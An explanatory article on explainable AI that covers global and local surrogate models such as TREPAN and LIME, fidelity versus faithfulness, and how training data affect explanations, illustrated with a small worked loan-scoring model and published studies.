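# Explaining AI models with surrogate models, clustering and training-data dependence

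## Three ways to explain a trained model

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. Engineers choose its general form and assemble examples, and an automatic procedure then uses the examples to set the numbers inside it. The finished model may score loan applications, recognise animals in photographs or write text. For most modern models, nobody can tell from those numbers why a given input leads to a given output. A model is called a black box when people can observe its outputs but cannot follow its working, either because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex. Explainable AI, or interpretable machine learning, is the field that tries to explain why such models produce the outputs they do.

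Older models needed less explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces the field back to the linear regressions of the early nineteenth century, in which each weight can be read directly as the effect of one feature. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. A neural network contains no such rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

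### How training sets a model's numbers

Training starts from examples that each pair an input with the correct output, such as a photograph with the label "dog". The model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes about the smallest possible case, a spam filter with one parameter. The filter counts the rude words in an email and sends the email to the spam folder if the count is above that parameter. Neural networks have far more parameters, and the same guide already mentions trillions.

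A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones. A common choice is the squared difference, averaged over the examples. For instance, a model might predict a taxi fare as w times the distance, where w is its only parameter. Suppose it has two training examples, a 1 km trip that cost €2 and a 2 km trip that cost €4. With w = 1, the model predicts €1 and €2. The squared errors are 1 and 4, so the loss is 2.5.

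The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, that is, how fast the loss rises as the parameter grows. Here the slope is −5, so a larger w would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

new w = old w − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the engineer picks. With a rate of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 1.5 and the loss falls to 0.625. Another step takes w to 1.75 and the loss to about 0.16, and further steps bring w closer to 2, which fits both trips exactly. The first slope of −5 is the sum of −1 from the short trip and −4 from the long trip. Each training example therefore pushes the parameters by a definite amount, although in a large model a great many pushes are combined in the same parameters.

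*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) describes the full procedure for training a network. The parameters start at random values, and each training step uses a small random batch of examples, because computing the gradient over all of them would take too much computation. Engineers also hold some examples back to test the network, because it can match its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Language models learn the same way. The input is a stretch of text and the correct output is the next word, so any text provides both.

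A network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and one more parameter called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Suppose the incoming numbers are 1 and 0.5. A neuron with weights 0.6 and −0.4 and bias 0.1 computes 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. A second neuron with weights −1 and 0.5 and bias 0.2 computes −1 + 0.25 + 0.2 = −0.55, which the function turns into 0. These results, 0.5 and 0, are the neurons' activations. The vector of all activations in a layer, here (0.5, 0), is that layer's representation of the input. In a large language model, such a vector has thousands of entries.

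Nobody assigns a meaning to any of a network's neurons. Donner and colleagues warn that real networks pick up patterns in the data that people only afterwards perceive as features, unlike the imaginary network they describe, which has one neuron for paws and another for claws.

### Three questions and their answers

One way to explain a black-box model is to find a simpler function that behaves like it. An analyst feeds inputs to the black box, records its outputs, and trains a simple model on these pairs, using the outputs in place of the correct answers. The simple model is called a surrogate model, and it is usually a short formula or a decision tree, a chain of if-then questions that ends in a prediction. People then study the surrogate instead of the original. Molnar and colleagues point out that this approach needs only the original model's inputs and outputs. They add that a linear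 formula with hundreds of features or a very deep tree is also hard to follow.

Clustering shows which inputs the model treats alike. The analyst runs many inputs through the network, collects the vectors that represent them at one layer, and groups those that lie close together. One cluster might hold mostly photographs with snow in them, but the procedure doesn't label it "snow". A person has to look at the photographs and name what they share. A property that people can name in this way is called a concept.

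*Which training examples made the model behave this way?* Training data attribution scores every training example by its effect on a chosen behaviour of the model, such as one prediction. Sorting by score gives a list with the examples that raised the output most at one end and those that lowered it most at the other. For a refused loan, the list would consist of past loan records.

The answers do not compete, because neither a list of old loan records nor a formula can correct the other. But the techniques behind them overlap. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Zhang, Han and colleagues compare methods that attribute an output to input features, training examples or internal components such as single neurons. They argue that all these methods use the same few tools: changing something and watching the output, computing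 gradients, or fitting a linear approximation.

The questions a person can pursue often depend on what they have access to. Clustering requires the model's activations, and training data attribution requires the training data and usually the parameters as well. Outsiders rarely have any of these for commercial language models. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the interfaces to most widely used models return, at best, probabilities for a handful of likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), and that those for the Claude and GPT-5 families return none. An outside auditor can still fit a surrogate to answers sampled from the model.

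### A loan model with eight possible applicants

An invented lender scores applicants with three inputs, each either 0 or 1. Income is 1 if the applicant earns above some threshold. Postcode is 1 if the applicant lives in one of a certain group of districts. Debt is 1 if the applicant already owes money. A higher score makes approval more likely, and the formula is

score = 0.1 + 0.4 × income + 0.4 × income × postcode − 0.1 × debt

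Three inputs with two values each allow eight kinds of applicant, so the whole behaviour of the model fits in one table.

| Income | Postcode | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Debt lowers every applicant's score by 0.1. Postcode affects only applicants with high income, raising their score by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9 without debt and from 0.4 to 0.8 with it. This is because the term income × postcode is 0 whenever income is 0. Statisticians call such a term an interaction. Because of it, high income raises the score by 0.4 in one group of districts and by 0.8 in the other. A real lender's model would have many more inputs and no formula that anyone could understand at a glance. A model this small is useful because anyone can check an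 explanation of it against the formula.

The interaction also shows why the scope of an explanation matters. A global explanation covers all inputs of interest, here all eight kinds of applicant. A local explanation covers a single prediction and inputs that differ only slightly from the one that produced it. "Your postcode made no difference" is correct as a local statement to an applicant with low income, but false as a global statement about the model. Molnar and colleagues describe global methods as explaining how a model behaves on average over a given dataset, so a global explanation can also change with the mix of applicants in the data.

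### Same answers by different routes

Suppose two programmers build the loan model. One writes a program that calculates the formula. The other's program stores the eight rows of the table and looks up the right one. The two programs give the same score for every possible applicant.

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the original model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Either program would be a surrogate for the other with perfect fidelity on the eight applicants. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the way the original model produces its outputs. "The program multiplies income by postcode" describes the calculating program faithfully but is false of the lookup program, which does no multiplication. This difference matters when someone edits a program or enters a new input. If the lender doubles the penalty for debt in the formula, four scores change, whereas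 editing one row of the stored table changes one score. If a clerk enters an income of 0.5, the calculating program returns a score, but the lookup program can't because its table has no row for that income.

Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction. Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) revives his terms for AI.

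Writers on explainable AI use these terms less consistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) uses both "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for how well an explanation captures the model's true behaviour. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace part of the confusion to an assumption they found behind many published tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two loan programs are a counterexample. If a surrogate's outputs differ from the model's, the surrogate is wrong somewhere, but matching outputs don't show that it reasons as the model does.

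Fidelity is easy to measure by comparing the surrogate's outputs with the original model's. For a local surrogate, as *Unifying VXAI* (2025) explains, researchers compare outputs only for inputs near the one being explained. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were used. Fidelity also does not measure whether predictions are correct. In the experiments of *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted the real data worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

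Trained networks also reach the same answers by different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some turned each number into an angle and added the angles. Others used a markedly different procedure, often running several imperfect copies of it in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later found that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Whether two networks work the same way depends on the level of detail, so anyone who claims that an explanation is faithful ought to say at which level.

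Even when researchers can see inside a network, several incompatible explanations of it can meet common standards of proof. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then listed every candidate explanation of certain kinds and tested each. Many different parts of the network reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own, and two different algorithms passed a strict test in which the researchers altered internal values and checked the effect on the output. An exhaustive search is possible in a network this small, but the result may not carry over to large ones.

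For language models, Chlenski and colleagues measured how far models that agree on answers also agree on what drives them. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded the odds that each model assigned to "yes". Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how the odds changed. They scored agreement between each pair of models by r², which is 1 when one model's figures are an exact linear function of the other's and 0 when they have no linear relation. The median was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. Some of that gap arises because most models get most questions right. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, agreement on the odds was 0.66 over all questions but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that share a correct answer. On questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, the gap could reverse,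 with more agreement on the effects of deletions than on the answers. The method also does not fully test faithfulness, because a passage with a sentence missing is another input, so the comparison is still between outputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation sounds. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement. They also doubt that calling an explanation "faithful" or "unfaithful" is much use, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and a determined critic will find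 an input where it fails. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and set of inputs.

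## Fitting a simple model to the whole of a complex one

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates a black-box model on all the inputs of interest. To build one, an analyst collects inputs, either real cases, such as past loan applications, or artificial ones that a program generates. The analyst fits the simple model to the black box's answers on these inputs, then compares the two models on inputs not used in the fitting.

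The analyst also has to pick a type of simple model, such as a decision tree. Another option is a rule list, an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. A third is an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can plot each contribution as a curve. A linear formula is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines. The programming takes little effort. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), a system that answers queries about decision trees, a few lines of Python train a neural network, collect the labels it predicts for its training inputs, and fit a tree at most three questions deep to those labels.

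Engineers use the term "surrogate model" differently, to mean a fast emulator of a slow simulation. Such an emulator may well be a black box itself, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*.

How the analyst measures fidelity depends on the type of output. If the black box sorts inputs into categories, the usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of held-out inputs that both models put in the same category. If it outputs numbers, the usual measure is R²:

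R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between the two models' outputs) / (sum of squared differences between the black box's outputs and their mean)

An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the black box exactly. A surrogate that always gives the black box's mean output gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value. R² is stricter than the r² that Chlenski and colleagues used to compare language models. If a surrogate's outputs were all too high by the same amount, r² would still be 1, but R² would be lower.

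### Two surrogates for the loan model

The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so an analyst can query it on all of them and has none left to hold out. If all eight count equally, the linear formula with the smallest squared error is

score ≈ 0.6 × income + 0.2 × postcode − 0.1 × debt

Because each combination of inputs occurs exactly once, every coefficient is the difference between two averages. Applicants with high income score 0.65 on average and the others 0.05, so the coefficient for income is 0.6. The averages are 0.45 and 0.25 for the two values of postcode, and 0.3 for applicants with debt and 0.4 for those without. The formula is off by 0.1 for every applicant, so its squared errors add up to 0.08. The squared distances of the eight scores from their mean, 0.35, add up to 0.90. R² is therefore 1 − 0.08/0.90, or 0.91.

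A tree-fitting program tries every possible first question and keeps the one that leaves the smallest squared error. Asking about income reduces the error from 0.90 to 0.18, whereas asking about postcode reduces it only to 0.82, and debt only to 0.88. The best second question is about postcode, asked only of high-income applicants, and it reduces the error to 0.02. The tree now has three end points, called leaves, and each leaf predicts the average score of the applicants who reach it. The tree's R² is 0.98.

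| Income | Postcode | Debt | Loan model | Linear surrogate | Three-leaf tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

A reader of the linear formula will wrongly conclude that postcode matters to everyone. An applicant with low income might move house to gain 0.2 points, and would gain nothing. A reader of the tree will correctly see that postcode matters only to applicants with high income, but will also conclude that debt is irrelevant, although paying off a debt would raise any applicant's score by 0.1. The tree can omit debt and still have the higher R² because R² mostly reflects the large effects.

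The agreement rate doesn't distinguish the two surrogates either. If the lender approves scores of 0.5 or more, each surrogate agrees with the model on seven applicants out of eight. Of the applicants with high income and postcode 0, the linear surrogate would approve the one with debt, whom the model refuses, and the tree would refuse the one without debt, whom the model approves.

High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that a second analyst with slightly different data would get the same coefficients. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) tested this by refitting surrogates to resampled data and checking how much the coefficients moved. On California Housing, a standard dataset of house prices, fidelity was moderate and the coefficients moved more than on any other dataset. On two engineering datasets, fidelity was also only moderate, but the coefficients hardly changed. The paper therefore recommends reporting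 both fidelity and stability.

### TREPAN and its successors

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) popularized fitting a decision tree to a neural network's answers. Its algorithm, TREPAN, was designed for the small networks of the time. Many earlier rule-extraction methods worked only on networks with a special structure or training procedure, but TREPAN only sends the network inputs and records its answers.

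Ordinary tree-fitting programs have very few examples for choosing the questions near the bottom of a tree, because each question divides the training examples among its branches. TREPAN avoids this problem by querying the network. At each point in the tree, it generates random inputs that fit all the answers on the path so far and has the network label them, until it has at least 1,000 examples for choosing the next question.

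TREPAN extends the leaf with the highest score, which is the share of inputs that reach the leaf multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that receives 30% of inputs with 20% disagreement scores 0.06, and one that receives 10% with 50% disagreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends the first. The tree's questions can take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", which would require several ordinary questions to express.

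Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets, limiting each tree to 15 questions. On held-out examples, the trees agreed with their networks 95.9% of the time for votes in the US Congress, 94.1% for heart disease, and 92.4% and 85.7% for two tasks in recognising parts of DNA.

TREPAN draws the value of each feature in its artificial inputs separately, so it can query the network about combinations that never occur, such as a toddler's height with an adult's weight. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) instead fitted a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions to the training data and drew whole inputs from it, which preserves some of the links between features. Their trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard algorithm that generates no new inputs, on all twelve combinations of task and black box they tested, though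 sometimes only slightly. For the six classification combinations, they measured fidelity by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Their trees scored 0.957 against CART's 0.945 for a model of breast cancer, and 0.900 against 0.818 for one of prostate cancer.

Bastani and colleagues also extracted ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of the corresponding questions in two trees were identical with 2,000 generated inputs per question, and 67% with 20,000. They prove that the trees converge on a single tree as the number of inputs grows, but at 20,000 about a third of the questions still depended on which inputs were randomly drawn.

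More recently, researchers have had a language model do the analyst's work. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) used records from a large clinical trial to train models that predict how stroke patients will fare over six months. Of the 32 models they made, 24 had a planted flaw, such as a reversed risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could query each model by running short programs but could not look inside it. It then had to write a surrogate formula for the model and list the model's problems.

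On the records of patients who joined the trial later, Astra's formulas had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for formulas the researchers fitted with a fixed procedure. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, with a mean R² of 0.941. Giving Astra access to the weights of two of these networks in separate runs hardly helped, raising R² from 0.947 to 0.951.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But a script the researchers had written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24 planted flaws, and Astra's instructions named the kinds of problem to report, so the result is weak evidence of how well Astra would find flaws that nobody expects. Astra also reported many other problems. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all checkable reports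 described something that a further check did not find in the model.

### Size against fidelity

A larger surrogate can match the black box more closely, but it is harder for people to read. For the loan model, the gains shrink quickly as the tree grows. A tree with two leaves, split on income, has an R² of 0.80. Adding a third leaf raises this to 0.98. An R² of exactly 1 takes six leaves, because the model gives six different scores.

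An intermediate tree can be more accurate than a smaller one but also more misleading. The three-leaf tree doesn't include debt. To add a fourth leaf, the program splits the group in which a question about debt removes the most error. It picks the applicants with low income because there are twice as many of them as in either of the other leaves. R² rises to 0.99, but a reader of the tree would now wrongly conclude that debt matters only for people with low income.

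The size a surrogate needs also depends on its type. A formula with a term for income × postcode needs only three terms and a constant to reproduce the loan model exactly, because the model has that form. The tree needs six leaves because it must repeat the question about debt in each of its three groups. For a model made of sharp thresholds, a tree would be smaller than a formula. Analysts rarely know in advance which type suits their black box.

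Craven and Shavlik let TREPAN's users set the limit on the tree's size, since in some fields only a very large tree would describe a network closely. In the stroke study, Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two features, compared with 42 terms for the formulas the researchers fitted. Astra's formulas were about three times as long and left 2.4% of the variation unexplained, down from 4.1%. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not take in such a formula at a glance.

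A surrogate can match some black boxes exactly. Many widely used models are ensembles, which combine the predictions of a large number of decision trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns any such ensemble into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every input. That tree can still be far too large to read. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given ensemble on every input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Analysts therefore usually estimate fidelity on a sample of inputs.

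The same survey suggests using optimisation software to lose less fidelity at a given size. This software can search for the best tree or rule list within a size limit, whereas ordinary programs choose one question at a time and never reconsider it. The search works just as well when the labels come from a black box instead of real outcomes.

### When the inputs change

A fidelity score holds only for the inputs the analyst measured it on. Suppose an auditor receives only applications from low-income people. The linear surrogate still misses each score by 0.1, but these four scores each differ from their mean by only 0.05. The surrogate's R² drops from 0.91 to 1 − 0.04/0.01 = −3, so the auditor would do better by always guessing the mean. The three-leaf tree predicts that mean, 0.05, for all four applications, so its R² drops from 0.98 to 0.

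The mix of inputs also affects the surrogate itself. In the linear formula, the coefficient for postcode is 0.2 because half of the applicants have high income. If only a tenth did, with the other features still evenly spread, the best coefficient would be 0.04, and if nine tenths did, it would be 0.36. Two analysts using different mixes of applicants could therefore correctly calculate different coefficients for the same model.

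In neural networks, this problem can stay hidden until someone tests for it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on strings of 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep, in which each closing bracket had to match the right opening one. The models learned to predict distant closing brackets perfectly on familiar patterns and almost perfectly on new ones. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

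The researchers simplified the attention mechanism of the network's second layer and left the rest unchanged, rather than fitting a separate model to the outputs. This mechanism compares vectors to determine how strongly each position in the string draws on each earlier one. The researchers compressed these vectors from 32 numbers to as few as four. On familiar patterns, the simplified network almost always made the same prediction as the original, but on new patterns it was often wrong where the original was right. Anyone who studied only the simplified network would therefore have underestimated what the original could do.

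Friedman and colleagues traced the errors to detail lost in compression. The compressed vectors capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which is often enough for familiar strings. But they lose some of the finer differences in depth that the original relies on for harder strings. The researchers also tried a different simplification, making each position draw on a single earlier position. The simplified network matched the original on all but the most deeply nested strings, where it misrepresented the original by doing slightly better.

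A similar gap appeared in larger models trained on Java code. Their simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component that seems to do this copying reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no visible gap, so new kinds of input don't always lower agreement. The models were still small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time.

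Later work found the same weakness in ordinary linear surrogates. For *Faithful to What?*, Jackson Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict California house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% by income, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. R² was about 0.65 within that range but fell to 0.289 for the tenth of homes with the lowest incomes.

### Fidelity to the model and fidelity to the data

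Eshbaugh's main concern was what fidelity tells people about the data. He defined the linearity score of a network f as the R² of the best linear surrogate g:

λ(f) = 1 − (mean of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

For the loan model with all eight applicants weighted equally, this is the 0.91 from above.

Eshbaugh first checked the score on artificial data that follow a wavy curve, x × sin(x), with some noise. The network fitted the curve well, with an R² of 0.98, but no straight line could imitate it, so λ was about zero. On the next dataset, medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92, which suggests that the surrogate captures nearly everything the network does. He then compared three models' predictions with the actual costs. The network reached an R² of 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78, and the surrogate reached only 0.67.

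A linear surrogate can easily be less accurate than a linear model fitted directly to the true costs. On the data used for fitting, the direct model has the smallest squared error of any linear formula, so the surrogate can at best match it. The surrogate also copies the network's mistakes, and the 8% of the network's variation that it leaves out may be what made the network more accurate than a linear model.

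The house prices give a stranger result. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle range and for the tenth of homes with the highest incomes. But the network's typical error in predicting prices was 0.52 in the middle range and 0.93 for the high-income homes, while the surrogate's was 0.72 and 0.84. The surrogate therefore predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle range but better for the high-income homes, where the network itself was less accurate.

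A surrogate can predict better than a similar model trained directly on the data. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees fitted directly to the training examples on all four datasets. For heart disease, they classified 81.8% of patients correctly, compared with 71.0% for a standard tree program and 84.5% for the networks. A good network improves the trees because it can label as many new examples as are needed to fit them. A surrogate's predictive accuracy should therefore be measured separately, against real outcomes.

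Even an exact copy of an accurate model can give a wrong picture of the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) points to the Rashomon effect, in which many models with quite different structures can predict the same data about equally well and yet can have contradictory explanations. In the stroke study, Astra extracted 601 unexpected relationships from the eight models without planted flaws, such as two symptoms together raising the risk more than expected. Only 11% of these relationships held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. When Liu and Yang first discarded every relationship that the training data did not support, the figure rose to 33%. An ordinary statistical search of the same data, with the same filter, reached 30% without using a black-box model.

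*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) trains two additive models on the same records, one to imitate a black box's risk scores and the other to predict the actual outcomes. Both models are sums of curves, so an analyst can subtract one from the other, feature by feature, to see where the black box departs from the outcomes. The researchers first tested the surrogate on a known scoring formula, which gives 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances of a police stop. The surrogate recovered these numbers and gave zero to all other features.

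Tan and colleagues then applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The surrogate of COMPAS showed low risk for 18- and 19-year-olds, whereas risk appeared highest for the young in the model of real outcomes. COMPAS also rated African Americans as riskier, and white people as less risky, than the recorded outcomes warranted. Tan and colleagues warn that those outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

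Such a difference can have several causes. Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, so both curves are uncertain there. The researchers also could not query COMPAS with new cases and had only the scores and features that journalists had obtained from one Florida county. They devised a test for missing information, which checks whether the surrogate and the model of outcomes err most on the same people. If they do, the black box probably uses an informative feature that is missing from the data. The test was positive for COMPAS, so part of what the surrogate attributes to age or race may belong to a feature that the researchers never saw.

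## Fitting a simple model around one prediction

The linear surrogate for the loan model gives postcode a coefficient of 0.2, which is right for no applicant because it averages 0.4 for some and 0 for others. A local surrogate is meant to avoid such averaging by imitating the model only on inputs close to the one being explained. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any model, because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Over 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of its many variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025).

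### How LIME works

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. These are words in a text, and segments, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels, in an image. In a table, the standard software sorts each numerical feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the data, so a part might be "age between 31 and 42". Ribeiro and colleagues call this list of parts the interpretable representation. LIME represents the original input as a string of ones, and changing a 1 to a 0 means deleting that word, painting over that segment or moving that number to another bin. The black-box model may use different features, so the software turns each string back into a full input before querying it.

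The program then creates random variations of the input, 5,000 by default for tables, and records the model's answer to each. It gives every variation a weight that falls with its distance D from the original:

weight = exp(−D² / σ²)

The number σ is the kernel width. A small σ gives weight only to close variations, whereas a large σ lets distant ones count almost as much. Finally, the program fits a linear formula to the model's answers, counting errors on heavily weighted variations more. Each coefficient is a feature attribution, which measures how much one feature contributed to this prediction.

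Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the simple model g that minimises the sum of an error and a penalty:

error + penalty = Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, z′ is a string of ones and zeros, z is the full input that z′ represents, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is. For texts and images, the paper allows at most K features, which amounts to an infinite penalty for any formula with more. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so the paper selects K features with the lasso, a regression method that shrinks coefficients until many are zero, and then refits their coefficients. The standard software for tables can instead use a ridge penalty, which grows with the squares of the coefficients.

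Such an explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one post, the words LIME ranked highest included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were about atheism. In the same paper, LIME highlighted the snow behind a husky that another classifier had mistaken for a wolf.

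To test LIME more systematically, the researchers trained models on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words LIME should find. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME identifies the features a simple model uses, but the experiment didn't test whether the coefficients were the right size.

Ribeiro and colleagues also described limits of the method. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", listing which image segments are present or absent can't explain the label. And if the model is far from linear even close to the input, no linear formula will describe it well there. The time needed to explain a prediction also depends on the model. On a laptop, it took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, while a prediction by Inception, a large image network, took about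 ten minutes to explain.

### One applicant, several widths

Suppose the lender's applicant has high income, postcode 1 and no debt, which give a score of 0.9. Keeping or changing each of the three inputs gives eight combinations, so an analyst can use all of them instead of a random sample. Each changed input multiplies a combination's weight by q, a number between 0 and 1. The applicant's own case has weight 1, a combination with one change has weight q, and one with two changes has weight q².

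The standard software for tabular data uses the same scheme. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the weight as exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of changed inputs and ν is the kernel width, so q is exp(−1/(2ν²)). A wider kernel brings q closer to 1.

Without a penalty, the best-fitting coefficients are

income: 0.4 + 0.4/(1 + q)

postcode: 0.4/(1 + q)

debt: −0.1

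The fraction 1/(1 + q) is the share of the total weight on cases with high income. As in the global surrogate, the coefficient for postcode is its effect in those cases, 0.4, times that share. The second part of the coefficient for income follows from the same argument.

| q | Income | Postcode | Debt | Surrogate's score for this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.1 | 0.80 |
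| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.32 | −0.1 | 0.88 |
| close to 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.1 | 0.90 |

With q = 1, all eight cases count equally and the result is the global linear surrogate. As q approaches 0, the coefficients approach the effects of changing one input at a time. The applicant's score would fall by 0.8 without the high income and by 0.4 with the other postcode. But the formula then becomes inaccurate for cases further from the applicant. It gives −0.3 to someone with low income, postcode 0 and no debt, whose real score is 0.1. All three rows of the table are calculated correctly and differ only in what counts as local.

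The problem is more serious for an applicant with low income. Postcode makes no difference to that applicant's prediction, but when q = 0.25 its coefficient is 0.08, because a fifth of the weight is on cases with high income. The coefficient approaches zero only as q approaches zero.

LIME's default width is large. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as √(0.75d) for d features, so even a variation that changes every feature has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51. For the loan model's three inputs, q would be 0.80 and the coefficient for postcode 0.22, close to the global 0.20. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give the default as 0.75√d instead, which lowers the smallest weight to 0.41. They, too, conclude that this default is not truly local. Running LIME on a table with its default settings may therefore give something close to an average over the whole model.

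### What the coefficients converge to

With random variations, the coefficients differ somewhat from run to run. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for tables and without a penalty, they settle on fixed values as the number of variations grows, and they worked out a formula for these values. It is simplest for a very wide kernel and p bins per feature:

coefficient = p/(p − 1) × (average output with the feature in its original bin − overall average output)

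Each input in the loan model has two values, so p is 2. The average score is 0.65 with high income and 0.35 overall. Multiplying the difference of 0.3 by 2 gives the 0.6 in the first row of the table.

A feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero in the surrogate. If the model adds up separate contributions from its features, each surrogate coefficient depends only on its own feature. If the model is linear, each surrogate coefficient is proportional to the model's coefficient for that feature.

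However, the proportionality factor can be zero. Suppose a model multiplies a feature by 10, and the feature's values are spread evenly between −10 and 10. LIME's coefficient is then 10 times the difference between the average value in the input's bin and the average of the other bins' averages. With four bins, an input of 1 falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose average is 2.5. The other three average −0.83, so the coefficient is about 33. With five bins, the same input falls in the middle bin, from −2 to 2. That bin and the other four both average 0, so the coefficient is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a linear model with ten features, where going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

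A zero here means that the input has a middling value, but most readers would take it to mean that the feature is irrelevant. The bins also produce sudden jumps. With four bins, the coefficient is about −33 for an input of −1 and +33 for an input of 1. Two inputs that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model gives them different outputs.

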